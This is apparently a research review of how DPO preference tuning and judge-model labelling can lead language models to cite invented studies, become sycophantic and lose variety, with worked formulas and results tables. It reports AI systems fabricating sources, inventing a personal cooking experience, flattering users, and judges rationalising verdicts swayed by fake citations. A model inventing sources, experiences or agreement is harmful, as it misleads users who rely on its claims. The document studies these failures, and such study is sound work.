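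Longer answers can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues asked two small chat models to respond to unsafe requests, labelled refusals as better, and trained the models on the resulting pairs. The refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training raised the probability of one refusal and lowered that of a very similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike, as measured from the model's hidden states, prevented the drop.

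The effect of displacement on invented sources is uncertain. Displacement was worst when the two answers produced similar hidden states, often in pairs where the rejected answer was longer. A long, polished answer chosen over a short, plain one would probably become more likely, because the two are less alike. Two equally polished answers that differ in one reference are more alike, so training on them might move probability to a third answer with yet another reference. Razin and colleagues did not test citations, and they suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following. Still, deleting every fake study from the chosen answers would not guarantee that a model stops producing them, because DPO can raise the probability of answers that appear nowhere in the data.

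### Does DPO change behaviour but not belief?

A common view is that preference tuning changes only how a model behaves, not what it "believes". This idea predates DPO's popularity. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference tuning. People judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that training after pretraining mainly teaches format and style.

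Later that year, Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, a method that puts a few restyled example answers into a base model's prompt and leaves its parameters unchanged. With these examples, the model behaved much more like an assistant. Lin and colleagues also compared base and tuned models token by token and found that many of the differences were stylistic.

These results show that a little data, or none, can produce an assistant's manner, but they leave open what else post-training changes. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They adjusted only the last layer of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter base Llama 2 models to imitate the outputs of the chat versions. This reproduced all of the chat versions' improvement on tests of safety and toxicity, but on average only 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA,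 a test of common misconceptions, and 58% on school mathematics.

One example question is about the total cost of some pastries. The base model with the adjusted last layer lays out its calculation as neatly as the chat model, but adds 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. It had acquired the style of a careful answer without the ability to get the answer right. Llama 2's chat models were trained with RLHF, not DPO, and the comparison covers all their post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

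The hypothesis is still under discussion, partly because its original wording was vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) restates it in terms of information, measured as the length of the shortest program that makes a given pretrained model do well on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. That is enough space for perhaps a thousand references in plain text. A much shorter program could contain the rule that claims need supporting studies, but not a catalogue of existing studies. So even if post-training adds very little information, it can teach a model to cite sources when it has not learned any relevant ones.

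*D-STEER*, a December 2025 preprint by Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, makes the strongest version of the claim about DPO. It argues that DPO teaches models "how to behave, not what to believe". It describes DPO as a form of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its hidden states.

When a model chooses between two possible next tokens, the difference in their log probabilities is the inner product of the hidden state with one token's vector minus the other's. DPO therefore pushes the hidden state along this difference between vectors, as in the example of "No" and "Never". From this, Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO moves every hidden state in roughly the same direction.

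They tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B, tuned with DPO on two public preference datasets. On new prompts, they compared the final hidden state before and after tuning and averaged the changes. Most of the individual changes were nearly parallel to the average, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.96 (1 means exactly the same direction). One direction accounted for most of the combined change, which is why they call it low-rank. When they subtracted the average change from the tuned model's hidden states, it behaved almost like the original model again.

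This is good evidence that a single vector can approximate much of what DPO did to one 7-billion-parameter model, but weaker evidence about DPO in general. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) builds on the preprint but points out that the identity covers a single comparison between two tokens. For two full answers, the identity holds exactly only where they first diverge. Different pairs of tokens give different vectors, so it also does not imply a shared direction.

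Jafari and colleagues use the standard DPO loss to train small additions to models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The resulting changes vary with the context, and how closely they match a fixed steering vector depends on the concept. Some variation is unsurprising, because the training covered many concepts at once and named the desired one in each example. Still, the results show that the DPO loss does not force a model's changes into a single direction.

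Raina and colleagues also set beta to 1, which makes the push fade after a gain of only a few nats. A small change is easier to approximate with one vector, so the result might look different with beta at 0.1. The location of the change is also uncertain. Raina and colleagues found it most concentrated in the upper layers, whereas the blog post *Alignment may be localized* reports that preference tuning in at least one model acted mainly through a few circuits in the middle layers.

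Other work on steering provides only partial support. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that one step of training on a simplified preference loss is equivalent to steering, but real training takes many steps. According to *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025), steering vectors from as few as a hundred preference pairs never did worse than DPO. Steering could therefore be a substitute for DPO, but similar results don't show that the two methods work in the same way.

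The part about belief is an interpretation. Raina and colleagues list TruthfulQA among their measures but give no score for it in their text. They do not test whether the tuned model's internal states still separate true statements from false ones, or whether it answers rephrased questions consistently. Laubrock's experiments came closer to such a test, and in them the gap between what the models represented and what they said arose during SFT.

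The preprint also cites two papers as showing that subtracting a vector can undo alignment, but the identifiers it gives lead to unrelated work: *Layer by Layer* (2024), on multi-task learning, and *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). These may be clerical mistakes, and they do not affect the preprint's own measurements, but they leave its claim of independent confirmation without support.

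Even if the steering account is right, the model could still easily invent sources. A fixed push that makes phrases such as "a controlled trial found" more likely after every claim would be enough. The model could cite Keller and Moser without acquiring a false belief about them, because it can write their names while representing only that the names fit the sentence.

### What if the better answer is also the truer one?

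DPO can also make models more accurate when the pairs differ in accuracy, and researchers have built pairs for this purpose. If we swap the labels in the pasta example, the chosen answer is the one in which the model admits it knows of no study. The loss still starts at 0.693, and a gain of 10 nats still lowers it to 0.313, but training now pushes the model towards the honest answer.

Rafailov and colleagues motivate DPO with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. That includes a reward for citing only real studies and one for sounding like a consultant. The objective does not measure truth, so the preference pairs determine which of these a model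 learns.

Even when labels correctly mark one citation as better than another, a model can apply the lesson to new questions only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes the studies it remembers from the names it is making up. If it lacks that signal, it may learn to cite less often or in a different style without learning which studies exist.

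## Why do preferred answers carry unsupported sources?

A model trained with DPO learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Invented studies can end up in the chosen answers in at least two ways. Raters may prefer an answer because it cites something. Or developers may take all the chosen answers from one model and all the rejected answers from another, in which case the trained model also learns any difference in how the two models cite.

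### Rating a source without checking it

A rater comparing two answers can judge their tone and clarity by reading them. To find out whether Keller and Moser ever timed penne, the rater has to search, and finding nothing doesn't prove the source was invented, because many real papers are hard to find. The survey of researchers mentioned earlier found that even people who are supposed to check references often don't.

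A person who cites a source has usually read something, so it is reasonable to treat the citation as a sign of care and reward it. A citation is a much weaker sign of care in text from a language model, which can produce one without having read anything.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which the two answers are alike except that one cites a study, and 30 of those studies are invented. A rater who looks up every study prefers the cited answer in the 70 pairs where the study is real and the uncited answer in the other 30. A rater who likes citations and looks up none of them prefers the cited answer in all 100. Training on the second rater's labels pushes the model harder towards citing, and those labels reverse the 30 pairs that could have taught it when not to cite. F-DPO, a variant of DPO, relabels misordered pairs of this kind.

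If the raters leaned towards cited answers, the reward model in RLHF can learn to score cited answers higher, because this helps it predict the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues described a similar process for agreement in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). As Blank and colleagues summarise it, a reward model can learn a general rule that agreeing with the user is good, even from data that contains nothing recognisably sycophantic. A rule that citations are good could plausibly arise in the same way.

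Judge models now do much of the labelling. For about 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing responses from those written by a pool of 23 open models. A judge that cannot search can check a source only against what it learned in training, so it is in much the same position as the model that invented the study.

The Olmo 3 labels do reward accuracy, at least on points that a strong model can assess from memory. Blank and colleagues used another model, Sonnet 5, to find pairs in which exactly one answer endorsed a false premise in the user's prompt. The labels favoured that answer only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. An unfamiliar study is harder to assess, because a judge may know nothing that contradicts it.

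### Fake references in front of a judge

Authority bias is the tendency to trust a statement because of its apparent source. In an early study, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues reported that fabricated citations made model judges less accurate.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built CALM, a framework that measures twelve biases in judge models. For authority bias, they took 150 pairs of answers from public DPO datasets and had a language model add a fake citation, such as a made-up book with an author and page number, to one answer in each pair. They then compared each judge's verdicts before and after the change. They also had the judges repeat some comparisons unchanged, because verdicts sometimes vary at random.

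| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a plain repeat | Verdicts that changed after a fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 9.6% | 22.1% |

The fake citation clearly affected ChatGPT, and it probably affected GPT-4o and Qwen2. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were nearly as unstable without it. With only 150 pairs, differences of a few points mean little. The measure also counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show how many verdicts moved towards the cited answer. Some did, since Ye and colleagues describe judges that gave the citations as a reason for their choice. Quotations and book references had more influence than web links.

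These judges are all two years out of date, but the test is close to real labelling because the answers came from preference datasets. Across all the biases, the judges were less stable on these pairs than on factual ones. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the two answers are often about equally good, so a superficial feature can decide between them. A developer who collects pairs that differ mainly in tone may well have the same problem, and even a slight preference for citations could matter if training amplifies it.

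### Does reasoning protect a judge?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it has more chances to notice that a reference proves nothing. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from it, with three ordinary ones. They added authoritative references to the answers labelled as rejected in four DPO datasets, so accuracy here means agreement with those labels.

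On average, the references did little harm. Accuracy went from 71% to 73% on one dataset, from 75% to 74% on another and from 65% to 64% on a third. On the fourth, Emerton-DPO, it rose from 66% to 74%, even though the references supported the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt a judge to check the claim more carefully.

Much of this gain may be noise. The paper tests four biases, and for each one the same five models first judged Emerton-DPO with nothing added. Their average accuracy in those four baseline runs was 73%, 66%, 69% and 75%. The authority test started from the 66% run, and the 74% average with fake references is within the baseline range. GPT-4o's apparent gain of 14 points, from 66% to 80%, may also be noise, because the model scored 76% to 80% in the other three baseline runs. DeepSeek-R1's gain is harder to explain as noise. It reached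 81% with the fake references and never scored above 73% without them, so extra checking could explain that model's gain.

### Judges that correct their own bias

In a newer experiment, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much larger errors. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite a true and a false answer to each of 500 TruthfulQA questions. The model added fake citations and scholarly jargon to the false answers and made the true ones casual or hesitant. One false answer, for instance, cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. The judges had to pick the correct answer and were already instructed to focus on facts and avoid bias.

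Because the rewriting changed both answers, a low score could come from the fake citations or from the weakened true answers. Yin and colleagues don't report the judges' scores on the original pairs, which would have helped to separate the two. A second test in the same paper provides a partial check. The researchers also used TruthfulQA for this test, but made the false answers sound certain and the true ones hesitant, without adding sources. The table gives the share of correct choices in both tests.

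| Judge | False answers sound certain | False answers cite fake sources | Fake sources, judge warned | Fake sources, judge reviews its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Citations misled the judges far more often than a confident tone did. When the false answers included fake sources, Gemma 4's accuracy was about chance. The true answers were hesitant in both the citation and confidence tests, so hesitancy alone probably doesn't explain the low scores with citations. If judges that label preference data behave like this, they would reward a model more for adding a source than for sounding confident.

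The last two columns show two attempts to correct the bias without training. In one, the prompt warns the judge about authority bias before it reads the answers. In the other, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for bias, and decides again. Claude Opus 4.6 originally got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong. The warning fixed 62 of these, and the review fixed 28.

The review often failed in a strange way. The judge would recognise that a citation was fake and the claim false, then conclude that its verdict was unbiased because the cited answer addressed the question more directly. In the paper's example, the question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. The judge notes that the paper was fraudulent, yet still stands by the answer that says it documented a link to vaccination. (That paper did exist, until *The Lancet* retracted it, so this is a false claim about a real source.)

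The judge also needs to be told which bias to look for. When Claude was prompted to review for "any systematic bias" without a specific one being named, accuracy was 80.8%, only two points higher than with no review.

Neither method makes a judge look anything up. The warning tells the judge to disregard references, which works here because every citation supports a false answer. In ordinary preference data, some citations are real and useful, and a judge given this warning would stop rewarding those too. A developer worried mainly about invented sources may accept this. Yin and colleagues did not train a model on the corrected labels, so it is unknown how much the correction would change what a model learns.

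### Citations in the user's prompt

Related research tests whether models accept a claim more readily when it comes with a citation. In these tests, the model answers a user who has cited something, whereas labelling involves choosing between two answers.

Part of the study by Wang and colleagues is closer to this second situation. The models answered multiple-choice questions with ten options, and the prompt included an authority's endorsement of a wrong option, such as one from a Harvard professor in a sample prompt. Average accuracy fell from 61% to 47% in mathematics and from 55% to 39% in chemistry, with similar drops in history and psychology. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 3 points in mathematics but 12 to 17 in the other subjects. Perhaps reasoning helps more when a model can work out the answer than when it has to remember it.

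*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, AuthorityBench. It uses 110,282 true and false claims about law, medicine, science and general knowledge. The prompts attach either real or fabricated citations to these claims, which gives four combinations and 220,564 prompts. Each claim also appears without a citation for comparison. Khurana and colleagues tested three models on the full set and four on a sample of 15,000. Another model, Qwen3 8B, had the correct labels and judged whether each response contained a hallucination.

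Fabricated citations raised every model's hallucination rate on true claims by between 3.2 and 22.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3%. Real citations also raised the rate in six of the seven models, so the presence of a citation seems to have mattered even when the citation was real. The prestige of the invented journal made almost no difference.

Khurana and colleagues say that a true claim with a fabricated citation was the worst condition for every model. In their results, however, Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 24.1% of these prompts and on 42.2% of prompts with a false claim and no citation.

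Their interpretation, that the models give way to authority, doesn't fit all of the data. A model that gave way to authority would accept more claims when they came with citations, so it would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. But a fabricated citation led Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini to make more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones. The citation seems to have made these models more likely to reject the claim it was attached to. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, and DeepSeek V3.2 barely changed on the false ones.

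So a model may distrust a citation from a user and still, as a judge, prefer an answer that contains one. AuthorityBench doesn't test whether this happens, because none of its tasks require a model to choose between two answers. Its results are most useful to people building systems that put retrieved sources into a model's prompt, and they provide little evidence about how invented sources get into preference data.

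### When the label depends on who wrote the answer

Many preference pairs have no rater who could be biased. In some Olmo 3 pairs, for example, the chosen answer always comes from the larger Qwen model. Developers prefer that model's answers because they are usually better, but training on these pairs also rewards every other trait that distinguishes them from the smaller model's answers.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is

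r(y) = log(p⁺(y) / p⁻(y))

where p⁺(y) is the probability that the model behind the chosen answers would write y, and p⁻(y) is the probability that the model behind the rejected answers would. The reward is high for anything that is more typical of the first model, whatever its merits.

As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the larger model cites a study in 40% of its answers and the smaller one in 5%. The ratio of these rates is 8, so citing a study carries a reward of about log 8, or 2.1. If both models cite a study in 40% of their answers, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, even though the chosen answers contain as many citations as before.

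Blank and colleagues tested this idea on sycophancy, again measured by how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, had nine models from three families write new answers to the same prompts, and trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 7B on different combinations. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation among the resulting students (R² = 0.76). The ratio for the original pair of teachers was 22.5.

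The contrast between chosen and rejected answers was important. When Blank and colleagues used SFT to train the same model on the chosen answers alone, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO. Six other methods that learn from both kinds of answer raised it at least as much as DPO did. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged also had less than half the effect of the full dataset. Blank and colleagues think those pairs had some effect because a judge tends to pick answers from larger models, which are often more sycophantic. If so, training on a judge's choices can pass on a trait that wasn't among the judging criteria.

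They could not find the trait in individual pairs. Removing the 60,000 pairs that the model's internal states suggested were most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had similar results with the same data. Their judge model labelled under 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected answers than chosen ones. Using an improved detector to remove 30,000 pairs helped only slightly. Penalizing the model during DPO for relying on an internal direction associated with sycophancy kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved most of the improvement on other benchmarks, in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

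Neither team measured citations, so it is unknown whether a habit of inventing sources spreads in the same way, but nothing in the formula rules it out. If the larger model writes in a professional tone and sometimes invents sources, the student could learn both habits even if no rater preferred either.

The size of the dataset probably matters, though. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 of the Qwen pairs to reach the full effect on sycophancy. A company that tunes a model for a professional tone on a few hundred pairs is much less likely to pass on such a faint trait. With so few pairs, it makes more sense to worry about citations plainly visible in the chosen answers, and someone could check all of those by hand.

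### Counting invented sources in the pairs

None of the experiments described here measured how often the chosen answers in public preference datasets cite sources that don't exist. The experiments show that a judge can favour an answer with a fake source, but the effect on training also depends on how often such answers appear in the data.

A useful count would have to include the rejected answers too, because DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers. If 5% of chosen answers contained an invented source, the pairs would on balance reward invention if the rate among rejected answers were 1%, and discourage it if that rate were 10%. The count should also separate real citations from invented ones, since a model that learns to cite more often may invent more even if every source in its training data is real.

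The Olmo 3 pairs are public, so anyone could run such a count with the kind of database search that Naboulsi used. But Naboulsi's judge model made enough mistakes to hide or create a gap of a few percentage points between chosen and rejected answers, so a person would need to check a good part of the sample by hand.

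## How does mode collapse turn a mild preference into a habit?

Preference tuning can exaggerate the preferences it learns from. If slightly more than half of raters like answers that cite sources, the tuned model may cite a source nearly every time, which is a form of mode collapse.

### From 55% of raters to 88% of answers

Suppose a model can answer a question with a source or without one, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the answer with a source. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two rewards is then log(p / (1 − p)). Putting this into the earlier formula for the best possible model, which RLHF and DPO share, gives

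odds after tuning = odds before tuning × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here the odds are those of citing a source, and the odds before tuning are those of the reference model.

With beta at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the reference model cites a source in half of its answers and 55% of raters prefer an answer with a source, the tuned model's odds of citing one are (0.55 / 0.45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1, so it cites a source in about 88% of its answers. If 60% of raters prefer an answer with a source, the odds are about 58 to 1 and the model cites one in about 98% of its answers.

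| Raters who prefer a source | Answers that cite, beta 1, starting from 50% | Beta 0.1, starting from 50% | Beta 0.1, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 7% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 28% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | 99.998% |

DPO amplifies a mild preference because its loss multiplies the preference margin, m, by beta before converting it into a probability. To match a 55% preference, σ(β × m) must equal 0.55. With beta at 1, a margin of 0.2 nats is enough. With beta at 0.1, the margin has to be 2 nats, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 7.4.

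*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result, in which the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference probability times p^(1/β). Dividing the probability of one kind of answer by that of the other gives the odds above. The 80% preference in the last row is the paper's example. The paper puts the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1, so the table's last two columns use the end of that range where the effect is weakest.

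One study traces mode collapse to the KL penalty, which rewards variety as well as closeness to the reference model, so lowering the penalty's weight, beta, weakens both. When the study's DPO-tuned model wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it frequently reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Giving variety its own, larger weight in training made the stories more diverse.

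Amplifying the majority's preference can be useful when raters disagree because of noise, because following the majority removes errors, as a vote would. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. But with citations, the minority may be better informed. If the 40% who preferred the answer without a source had looked up the study and found nothing, tuning would override the raters who had checked.

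### Real training runs

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, but a real run may stop short of that point or overshoot it. It can overshoot because most preference pairs have a single label, so the loss on any one pair keeps falling as its margin grows. The 55% split exists only across many similar pairs, and a model that memorises individual pairs may not reproduce it.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* provides indirect evidence that the amount of training matters. Its experiments trained models to favour one side in everyday decisions where cultural values such as individualism and collectivism conflict. That side dominated the models' ordinary answers more as training went on, and holding the model less tightly to its starting point had a similar effect. The change carried over to new topics and free-form answers, although training used only multiple-choice questions.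 In the DPO runs, every label favoured the same side, so they do not test how a 55% preference grows.

The models also became worse at arguing for the other side when a prompt told them to. If a citing habit behaved the same way, an instruction to cite only known studies would become less effective as training continued. The experiments did not involve citations, so this is a guess.

### Citing with nothing to cite

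A model that cites a source in almost every answer will do so even when it remembers no relevant study. This is an inference from the formula, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose a model gets 100 questions and remembers a relevant study for 40 of them. If it cites a source in half of its answers, regardless of what it remembers, it gives 20 real sources and 30 invented ones. If tuning on a 60% preference raises its citation rate to 98%, it gives about 39 real sources and 59 invented ones. The invented share is still 60%, but readers see nearly twice as many invented sources.

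The result would be very different if the raters checked sources. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so raters can prefer a source on some questions and no source on others. If 60% of them preferred the uncited answer on the 60 questions where no study existed, the same amplification would cut the citation rate on those questions from 50% to under 2%, leaving about one invented source. The model would still need some internal signal of which questions those were.

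A preference too slight for anyone to notice could produce a large change. In Naboulsi's tests of OLMo 2 13B, the share of answers with a citation rose from 54.9% after SFT to 76.1% after DPO. In the formula, with beta at 0.1, a 52.4% preference for answers with a citation would be enough to produce that rise. This is only an illustration, not an estimate of what the model's raters preferred, because its preference data covered much more than requests for published work.

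### Do raters simply prefer familiar text?

One explanation for mild preferences is typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, conventional text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposed it as a cause of mode collapse. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), raters tend to favour the response a base model is more likely to produce, even when both are equally correct.

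Suppose two phrasings are equally good, and the reference model uses one 60% of the time and the other 40%. Suppose also that the reward includes a bias toward likely text, equal to 0.2 times the log of the reference probability (0.2 is only illustrative). With beta at 0.1, the formula for the best possible model raises each reference probability to the power 3 (1 + 0.2 / 0.1) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The more common phrasing rises from 60% to 77%.

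Typicality bias could help explain why tuned models settle on stock phrases, but it explains citations less well. If base models seldom cite sources, as was true of OLMo 2 13B, raters who favour typical text should, if anything, prefer answers without them. A preference for citations seems more likely to come from raters associating them with care and authority.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the remedy that gave Zhang and colleagues' paper its name. The prompt asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), this worked about as well as, or worse than, asking for many answers at once. That result counts against the remedy's usefulness but does not test whether raters have the bias.

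### An early mistake about the cause

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often produces only a few types of picture. A writer known as janus applied it to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay about OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same reply, that there is no one answer. It often assigned a probability above 99% to a single next token. It strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, whereas the base model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

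The repetition was more than a lack of randomness in choosing words. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, made little difference at 1.4 and produced incoherent answers at 1.9. When janus rewrote part of an answer about bugs and let the model continue, the model often returned to almost the same ending.

In the original title, janus attributed the mode collapse to RLHF. janus later added a correction, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had said only that it used a "similar but slightly different" method. By then janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the explanation. The observations were still sound, but outsiders could not identify the cause from them without copies of the model from before and after each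 training stage.

### Where do models lose variety?

Researchers now have such copies for some open models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B, Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table gives each change as a share of the base model's diversity.

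| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Both versions lost most of their variety during SFT, but DPO had a much larger effect on Instruct than on Think. Karouzos and colleagues connect this to the training data. Two related models wrote the SFT answers for Think, whereas those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Think had so little variety left after SFT that DPO could remove only a little more. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model and restored some of the lost variety.

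The answers became more alike in content, even though measures of varied vocabulary and phrasing held steady or rose. A check for repeated phrases could therefore miss a model that ends every answer with a study, as long as it introduces each one differently.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On one set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the narrowing remained when researchers counted only correct programs, so most of it came from removing wrong ones. In creative writing, a judge model rated the tuned models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories for each prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

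An earlier experiment also suggests that the source of the data matters. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries and scored how much the summaries differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. DPO models trained on human preferences scored 0.23, lower than a model trained with SFT alone. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote every preferred summary and the human-written summaries were the rejected ones, scores after DPO and similar methods fell to 0.06 or 0.07. Reinforcement learning preserved somewhat more variety than DPO.

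Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the narrower summaries reflect consistent facts and not "varied hallucinations". They also warn that models trained this way may imitate a field's style without factual grounding. They measured neither, and the diversity scores cannot show whether the repeated facts are true, since a model that repeats the same invented fact sixteen times is as consistent as one that repeats a true fact.

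### An engineer answers a cooking question

A model can apply a writing style learned on one subject to others. In the same study, Karouzos and colleagues tuned models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. Many of the cooking answers read as if an engineer had written them, and the judge model often still counted them as helpful.

In the paper's main example, a user asks whether chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey serve any purpose. The DPO-tuned Llama model explains at length how they stop fat from smoking or catching fire, and adds, "I've had this happen once, luckily I caught it early." The model has never cooked, so it has invented an experience to support its advice. The base model's shorter answer contains no such claim.

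Karouzos and colleagues present the example as evidence of an engineering persona and do not discuss the invented experience. One example can't show that DPO caused the invention, especially as the model had also been through SFT on the same forum. But it illustrates how a harmless feature of the training data can become a falsehood. A person on a forum who mentions a kitchen fire may well have had one, but a model that learns to write like that person can claim the same experience without having had it.

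### Persona collapse in advice

Large commercial models also settle into a single manner. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human replies to 1,280 personal situations on Reddit with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three leading models from late 2025. A judge model sorted the replies into five personas. The "Healer" comforts people while respecting their ability to decide for themselves. The other four challenge the person constructively, give neutral practical advice, comfort without helping the person face reality, or offer only harsh cynicism.

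Between 91.3% and 99.8% of each model's replies were Healer replies, compared with 46.2% of human replies. With other judge models, the gap differed in size but not in direction. Nobody outside the companies can say which stage of training produced this, but Kumar and colleagues traced a similar change in Olmo 3 7B. Healer replies made up 26.9% of the base model's replies, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the finished model. As with diversity, SFT accounted for most of the change and DPO added to it.

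The finished Olmo model could still take another approach, but it rarely did so unprompted. It made six attempts at each case that called for a constructive challenge, and it offered one at least once in only 7.9% of those cases. On a smaller set of situations, guidance drawn from a human reply roughly tripled the success rate. Simple classifiers could also predict the right approach from the model's internal states more reliably than the model took that approach in its replies.

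So a model can contain information that a situation calls for a different kind of answer and still give its usual one. Similarly, a model might have an internal signal that it remembers no relevant study and cite one anyway because its answers normally include citations, though Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

Making a model more varied does not necessarily make it better. Training Olmo to imitate the human replies made its range of personas about as wide as the humans', but much of the new advice was cynical or encouraged unhelpful behaviour. People ranked the models trained this way above the original only about a quarter of the time.

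### Does training always reduce variety?

Mode collapse is not inevitable. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers from a model match and divided this by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. They tested four Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

On three large opinion surveys, three of the models started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth started close to 1. On programming problems, where variety was measured by how similar two programs were, both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied. SFT on human answers brought the models closer to the human level, whether they had started above or below it. After training on more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1.

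Smaller amounts of data sometimes made things worse. The smaller Qwen model, which began closest to the human level, reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey early in training before it recovered. This is reason for caution about tuning on a few hundred examples, although the experiment used SFT rather than preference pairs.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the chance that two answers match differs between the model and the human data by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 10 percentage points. A model that imitates its data closely enough must therefore be about as varied as the data.

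The guarantee does not apply to preference tuning because preference tuning has a different target. If 55% of people's answers cite a source, enough SFT on those answers should produce a model that cites one about 55% of the time. But if 55% of raters prefer answers that cite a source, preference tuning with beta at 0.1 moves a model that starts out citing 50% of the time towards 88%. Skobelev and colleagues accept that this kind of narrowing persists as preference data grows.

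### Collapse without falsehood

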